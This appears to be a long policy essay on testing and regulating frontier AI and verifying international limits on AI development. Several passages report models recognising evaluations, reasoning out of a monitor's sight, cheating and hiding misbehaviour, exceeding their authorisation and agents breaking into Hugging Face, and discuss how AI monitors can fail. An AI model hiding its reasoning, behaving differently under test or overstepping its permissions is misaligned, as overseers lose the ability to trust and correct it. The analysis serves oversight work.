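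Apollo Research and OpenAI tracked this tendency, called evaluation awareness, during one experimental training run and found that the rate at which the model showed it rose from 2% to 20.6%. The true rate may have been higher, because the researchers could count only the awareness they could see. A single experimental run can't establish how common evaluation awareness is in released models, and a model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently. Still, a tenfold rise within one run means that a test that worked early in training may be less informative by the end.

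The usual way to check is to read the model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other AI systems can search these for signs of deception. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well this works. OpenAI has said that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside study, suggests one reason for concern. It tested the model without letting it write out any reasoning. Astra's 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but it solved so many of the tasks that the horizon could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. An earlier forecast from the same project, based on data up to April 2026, was that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra can therefore do perhaps half an hour's worth of human thinking without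 writing down anything a monitor could read.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes a model that cheated and hid misbehavior fairly openly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators cannot tell from an ordinary pre-release test whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehavior better. According to METR, they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

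### Legislative and technical speed

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, 63 months later. METR previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Even at that rate, they would have grown about 500-fold over those 63 months.

The pace has since increased. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no sign of that slowdown yet, since their doubling time of 3.6 months is also about tenfold a year. The table uses a slightly slower rate, doubling every four months.

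| Process | Duration | Growth in the time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| One METR time-horizon evaluation | about 2 weeks | 8% |
| METR's study inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | about 1.6 times |
| Setting up the testing programme in S. 2938 | 90 days | about 1.7 times |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to legal force | 12 months | 8 times |
| The Omnibus delay to the EU's main high-risk duties | 16 months | 16 times |
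| The EU AI Act, from entry into force to enforcement on general-purpose models | 24 months | 64 times |

These figures describe software tasks, and a model that can handle tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. But they show that testing is much less of a bottleneck than legislation. Amodei worried in June that even the steps governments were starting to take were at least a year behind the technology, and at the rate in the table, the length of tasks that models can handle increases another eightfold in a year.

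Legislators can avoid much of this problem by writing general duties into the statute rather than named benchmarks or fixed scores, which become outdated as models improve. A duty to assess the risk of losing control still applies after models' time horizons double. The EU put that duty in the Act and most of the detail in a Code that is easier to revise. An agency can also act quickly under powers it already has, as the American government did when it used export controls against two Anthropic models.

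Even with good access, though, evaluators can fall behind. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models as of 15 July. METR published its judgment that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold on 5 November, 16 weeks later. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, one in August or September and another in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

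Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration changed just as quickly, rising from at least 1.5 times the earlier rate to 1.7 and then 1.9 in about six weeks, according to the blog thezvi. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was the highest because it included models Anthropic had not released. A regulator that tested only public models would have missed part of the change.

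Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that the problem will get worse because each faster generation leaves less time to check whether the next model is safe. A compulsory waiting period would set a minimum time for testing, and evaluators already working inside the company could start sooner than METR's visitors did, but neither would help much if the evaluators didn't know what to look for.

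### When a good result expires

Regulators could save time by relying on tests of earlier models, as evaluators already do. METR had found that small further developments of GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from a model operating outside human control. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged it a low-risk incremental improvement and applied the earlier finding to it, after checking that nothing important to the risk had changed in the model's design, its training incentives or what it could do in the world.

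Anthropic similarly argued in a 2025 report that the sabotage risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible, and that this assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)).

Accepting an old test result for a new model is reasonable when the changes are small, but small changes add up. Suppose a regulator accepts an old result whenever a new model's horizon is no more than 50% longer than its predecessor's. After five such releases, the horizon can be more than seven times as long without anyone having repeated the original test.

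A larger change can invalidate a result at once. If a model passed a test because it couldn't do something harmful, the result doesn't apply to a successor that can. If it passed because a safeguard stopped it, a more capable model may get past the same safeguard. If it passed because it behaved well, the examiner has to consider whether the successor is better at recognising when it is being tested.

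After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and that Astra never did. Within weeks, the company shelved Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1, over the same fault. OpenAI may have used different tests on Astra and GPT-6.1, so the results may not be directly comparable. Even so, anyone who had approved GPT-6.1 on the basis of Astra's score would have been wrong.

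Testing is hardest for superintelligence, because every system available to test is weaker than the one people are worried about. Barrett and colleagues developed a method for finding ways people could lose control of an AI system. They say it is an open question whether the method can be used on AGI or superintelligence, and that there can be no evidence at present that it can. There can be no such evidence for any other method either.

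### Government institutes with technical staff

People often reply that governments should employ staff who can do the testing themselves. Some evidence suggests that they can. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could do mathematics tasks that take about 30 minutes without written reasoning, which agrees well with the independent estimate above. The Institute also recorded many of the unauthorised actions that AI agents took during tests in 2026.

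Private evaluators are not an adequate substitute for a regulator, which would need to examine every model the law covered. METR warns that its published time horizons are an incomplete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and sometimes skips a release. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no estimate.

Evaluators' access also depends on company policies, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. OpenAI could legally have blocked METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol if they relied on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic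 could have vetoed publication and made no redactions, but a less cooperative company might have.

A government institute could require developers to hand over the evidence. It could also read trade secrets without publishing them, which would partly address Anthropic's concern about giving competitors a roadmap. The EU's AI Office can already demand evidence but has little experience of doing so. Britain's institute has been testing for longer but still needs developers' consent.

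### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Another reply is to make the developer prove its model is safe by writing a safety case like those in Aguirre's plan. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. The operator identifies the ways a disaster could happen and explains, with evidence, why each is sufficiently unlikely. A regulator then looks for gaps.

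The simplest safety case for an AI model argues that the model can't cause a given disaster. If it can, the developer has to show that its safeguards would stop the model, or that people can trust the model not to try. Each argument needs evidence that is harder to get than the one before, so safety cases will be hardest to write for the systems where they matter most.

The main advantage of rules that assign the burden of proof is that they settle who loses when the evidence is unclear. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's policy. The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's best estimate was about twice the earlier rate, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3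 times that rate. With so wide a range, a regulator could not prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic could not prove that it hadn't, so the outcome would depend on which of them had the burden of proof.

Developers have already published arguments of this kind, and outsiders have found serious faults in them. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought had little value as evidence because of its small sample, framing and other flaws. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them 12 times as productive. METR also considered these estimates very weak evidence.

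The August report had a different fault. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, added that it was plausible the company did exceed that factor. The public version wasn't false, since the central estimate was slightly below two, but a regulator who saw only that version would have thought the company was more certain than it was.

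These reviews are good evidence that expert readers can spot a weak safety case, but there is much less evidence about what happens after they do. Safety cases have a mixed record in other fields. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, and an official inquiry found that its safety case had been little more than a paperwork exercise. The people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer could easily make the same assumption after releasing several models without a disaster.

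### AI systems as evaluators

If models improve too quickly for people to check, regulators could use AI to do some of the checking. The best evidence that this can work comes from using AI to read large amounts of text. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) warned that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. This work would be more difficult for models whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

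AI is much less useful for deciding what to test. METR's staff rejected every evaluation that the models designed for them in November, so people still have to identify the dangers and design tests for them. AI can speed up checking results, which takes evaluators days, but it does little yet to speed up building a new test, which takes them months.

Regulators are also limited in which models they can use to check others. In an experiment that METR (2026) described in February, one model did a task while another looked for signs that it was secretly pursuing a second one. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. A regulator can use a strong, well-understood model to monitor a weaker one, but it would have to monitor the most capable model in existence with a weaker model or with another copy of the same model, which might share its faults.

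## Whether limits can be enforced between rival states

A regulator that distrusts a company's test results can send inspectors, but no government has the right to inspect a laboratory in a rival country. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would need another means of verification, the arms control term for checking that the other side is complying.

### When verification changes the choice

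Suppose two states can each stop work on superintelligence or continue. Each thinks a race is dangerous and would rather both stop than both continue. The worst outcome for either is to stop while the other continues and wins. The table shows how much one state values each outcome, on an arbitrary scale.

| | The other state stops | The other state continues |
|---|---|---|
| This state stops | 3 | 0 |
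| This state continues | 2 | 1 |

With these values, neither state wants to cheat. A state that knew the other had stopped would stop too, because it would get 3 instead of 2. But if it thinks the other has only a 40% chance of stopping, then stopping is worth 1.2 on average and continuing 1.4, so it continues. It will stop only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to stop. Two governments that both want to stop can therefore end up racing because they mistrust each other, and verification can prevent this just by showing each what the other is doing.

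Now suppose that continuing alone would bring a decisive advantage worth 4 instead of 2. Continuing is then the better choice whatever the other state does, so reassurance isn't enough, and inspectors must be able to catch cheating. If they catch it with probability d, and detection leads to a race worth 1, cheating is worth 4 − 3d on average. Restraint is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice if the chance of detection is above one in three.

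The required chance of detection rises with the value of winning alone. If winning alone is worth 10, inspectors must catch more than 78% of cheats, and if it is worth 100, about 98%. The required rate therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about superintelligence. If they agree with Trump that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", detection would need to be near-certain. But a leader who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence has little reason to want it first, so reassurance may be enough.

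Even a high chance of detection won't deter cheating if the detection would come after the cheat has won, or if nobody is willing to respond. False alarms can also end an agreement. If inspectors had a 5% chance each year of wrongly accusing a state, and one accusation ended the agreement, it would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years even if both sides complied throughout.

### Chips, data centres and people

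Scher and Thiergart surveyed the available verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They assumed that governments badly wanted an agreement to work and that any cheater would be a well-funded, skilled state. Scher later co-wrote the MIRI draft agreement, which relies on many of these methods. The table's readiness column follows the 2024 survey.

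| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Chips missing from a declared data centre | Could start at once | Where the site is and how large |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that someone has moved or smuggled | Needs chips with better protection against tampering | Possibly only a rough location |
| Limits on connections between chips | A declared site joining a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology | The physical layout, but no code |
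| Secure processors attached to chips | Forbidden work, or links to forbidden chips | Under two years to design and test one version | Very little, if the design works |
| Re-running recorded work | False records of what the chips did | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and data, if that data centre leaks |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Long precedent in other fields | Whatever the person knows |

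The survey found that most methods needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. So governments that wanted to act quickly could start with inspectors and cameras, if they were willing to let a rival's experts into some of their most sensitive buildings.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres, because hidden sites are difficult to find and few companies can make advanced chips. Each state would declare its chips, and inspectors would then count them and install cameras to check that they weren't moved. Small errors matter, because if a country owned a million chips and inspectors missed 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could carry out a run of 10^25 operations in about a month, assuming each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

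A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within four milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometres from the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. A state that extracted the key could put it in another device, leave that device at the declared site, and move the chip elsewhere.

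Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are being used for. One approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Chips that train a model together repeatedly exchange adjustments to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes. At ten megabytes per second, a single exchange with another group would take more than two days. The group could still answer customers' questions, because 100,000 words of text take up less than a megabyte.

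Secure processors could enforce such limits automatically. Each would sit beside an AI chip, control which other chips it could communicate with, and save snapshots of its memory to check against the work its owner had declared. Its casing would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could fit one version to existing chips.

Otherwise, a data centre could keep records of all its work and let inspectors re-run samples. It would then have to show that the unexplained computing time was too short for a forbidden run. A centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, needs about 700,000 chip-hours. The centre would therefore have to account for more than 99% of its computing time. Measuring electricity use would be less intrusive, but a determined state could probably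 disguise a training run as other work.

States might also want to test each other's models. Some chips can already run code that both sides have approved without revealing either side's secrets to the other. This helps to prove that the model being tested is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand attacks by a determined state. Inspectors would also face all the problems of testing described earlier.

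Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal what a chip count would miss, such as a project running on undeclared hardware. They work best when many people know the secret and can speak safely. It is much harder to uncover a project this way when it is run by a small team under military guard, whose families would suffer if anyone talked.

### Distributed training and better algorithms

Developers used to need one huge data centre for a large training run. Distributed training lets several smaller ones share the work, and researchers are finding ways to do this over ordinary internet connections. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips communicated about 500 times less than in normal training, with similar results on small models. Such methods would make a limit on connection speeds less effective.

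In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread across three continents. The training took about 6 × 10^22 operations by the usual rule of thumb, enough to require approval under the MIRI draft. Frontier runs are far larger, but a state that wanted to hide one would have reason to accept the cost and delay of spreading it across sites. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

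Better algorithms also make enforcement harder. If they keep cutting the compute needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year, inspectors who start by looking for clusters of 5,000 chips would have to look for clusters of about 60 after four years. Far more universities and companies have 60 chips than have 5,000. Inspectors would need more staff and more intrusive powers just to remain as effective.

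### Verifying limits on research

The MIRI draft restricts research to stop this decline, but ideas are much harder to observe than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 operations. Eight such chips can perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The MIRI draft wouldn't require anyone to declare one, since it allows up to 16 chips outside monitored sites.

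But researchers also have to test new algorithms at larger scales, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail there. A research team therefore eventually needs more chips, which makes it easier to detect. Relatively few people have the necessary skills, and most law-abiding scientists and investors would leave a field that had become criminal. Scher estimates that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

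Restrictions that caused such a fall in research effort could achieve a lot without catching everyone. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to effort, then at 10% of today's effort the compute needed for a given capability would take about 42 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of a little over four. This calculation assumes that people do the research, but AI systems could replace the missing scientists, and they are easy to copy and hard to find. However, spying on an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than spying on a person.

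Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Several, including intelligence gathering, international search warrants and sting operations, are meant to expose secret projects. He suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A country that joined the agreement could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's whole family.

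Known AI companies would face closer supervision. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI could read all the companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets if both sides trusted the AI. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that approved methods can't explain.

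Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should prohibit. It is reasonable to leave that decision to others, but inspectors couldn't begin until someone had made it. A method that reduces the cost of running chatbots might also reduce the cost of a forbidden training run. If two governments classified such a method differently, each could honestly accuse the other of cheating.

### US-China contacts after the September summit

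The United States and China are talking about AI, but not yet about limits that anyone would need to verify. They held their first dialogue on the subject during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

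On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue, but it is unclear whether that meeting took place.

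A warning channel could be useful even without limits on AI. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might have suspected the American government. A prompt call from Washington could have prevented retaliation, but only if Washington had known what happened. In the real attack, OpenAI took more than a week to work out its own role.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi in broader terms, saying that the two countries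 should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This wording would cover loss of control of a civilian system as well as a weapon.

In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding between Trump and Xi seems to cover many more operations, but Volný asks in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander would have to approve every strike or just the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how the rule would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A rival couldn't easily check compliance either, since an officer who studies a plan looks the same from outside as one who clicks "approve" without reading it.

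Neither leader has accepted a limit on developing AGI. In Shenzhen, Trump said America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

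Those controls could make verification easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments would have to take part. But Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own supply. If China succeeds, tracking the world's chips will depend on inspectors having access to Chinese factories, and American export controls will give Beijing less reason to admit them.

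Military contacts have gone further. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and the two armed forces are slowly negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet in December for the fourth time in 2026. These talks might build some of the habits that an AI agreement would need, but they don't commit either side to allow inspections of data centres.

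### What Europe and other middle powers can do

Middle powers control parts of the chip supply chain that both the United States and China need, though they can't make either country stop. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could make sales conditional on tracking and tamper-resistant hardware. A coalition would work better, because a country that imposed conditions alone would invite pressure from both sides.

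The Netherlands shows how hard it is to use this leverage. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers jointly called for stronger international governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations. The Dutch minister also rejected an American bill to tighten restrictions on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and said his country would decide its own export controls. This independence makes the Dutch government a more credible go-between, but it also means Washington can't count on it to enforce American policy.

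Europe could also provide places and people that both sides trust. The nuclear inspectorate is based in Vienna and the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. A neutral country could host the shared data centre needed to re-run computing records, and train inspectors before any agreement exists. Middle powers could try the methods on their own data centres first. This would show Washington and Beijing what inspectors see and how often they make mistakes, which matters because a false alarm between the two could do serious harm.

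Countries other than the United States and China could adopt limits among themselves. On its own, this would do little about laboratories in California or Beijing, although it would keep them from moving to a participating country. The EU could also use access to its market as leverage, but its rules mostly apply only once a model is on sale.

### A single government project

Governments could instead take over AGI development, leaving one project per country to watch rather than many firms. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how the US government might do this more safely, without taking a position on whether it should. The president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to claim so much of the country's computing power that private companies could no longer train frontier models, but lawyers dispute how far this authority extends.

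Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model. Staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and work could continue past certain checkpoints only with a safety case. Urgent warnings would go directly to top leaders, as they do in the American system for critical intelligence. In its first year, that system cut the time for such messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

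The project would also include a verification programme, with a team developing ways to check compliance with future agreements, including controls built into chips, and working with other countries on common standards. A separate division would follow rivals' progress and plan for crises such as the theft of a model. The project would start its diplomatic preparations early and remain willing to abandon the race if it found no safe way to continue.

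Replacing private frontier AI work with a government project could make an agreement between rival states easier to negotiate. A president can order a government project to stop without first persuading several companies and their shareholders. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit and fewer researchers to interview, provided the government really had ended private frontier work.

But a rival might see the project as proof that the United States meant to win. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. In the first version of the two-state example, China would continue too if it concluded that the United States was less than 50% likely to stop. The secrecy that protects the model from theft would also make it harder to reassure anyone. The government would also be supervising itself, and a board may find it difficult to halt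 a project if the president thinks its purpose is to beat China.

### How far nuclear inspection is a guide

Much of a nuclear inspector's work is checking a country's records of uranium and plutonium against measurements. Inspectors also use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved the material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so it knows how large a discrepancy it must be able to find. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but they would have no comparable threshold. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is fairly stable because it depends on physics, whereas nobody knows how much computing would produce superintelligence, and better algorithms reduce that amount every year.

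Nuclear work also leaves physical traces, such as particles of enriched uranium that inspectors can find in samples wiped from surfaces. But a chip used to train a forbidden model looks no different afterwards, and can soon be doing ordinary work such as processing hospital records. The finished model fits on a few hard drives that someone can carry out of the building, so removing the chips after training would achieve little.

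A useful idea to borrow from nuclear arms control is breakout time, which is how long a state would need to build a weapon if it expelled inspectors. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep it about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. A state that seized a data centre with 100,000 chips would need about nine and a half months to carry out a run of 10^27 operations, Aguirre's proposed limit. With a million chips, it would need about a month. Negotiators could therefore lengthen breakout time by limiting how many chips a country keeps where it could connect them, but a threefold improvement in algorithms would cut that time by two-thirds.

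Inspections in other fields also show that a legal right to inspect is not enough. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was able to run part of its secret nuclear weapons programme at a site that the IAEA visited regularly, because inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member can't refuse, but according to Scher, no member has ever demanded one. An AI treaty could contain the same power, and it could also go unused if governments feared that using it would expose their own laboratories to a search.

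The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their missile sites only in 1987, after decades of nuclear rivalry. Their earlier agreements had relied heavily on satellites, which could count missile silos. Satellites can also find a large data centre by its power lines and cooling equipment, but satellite images can't show whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.
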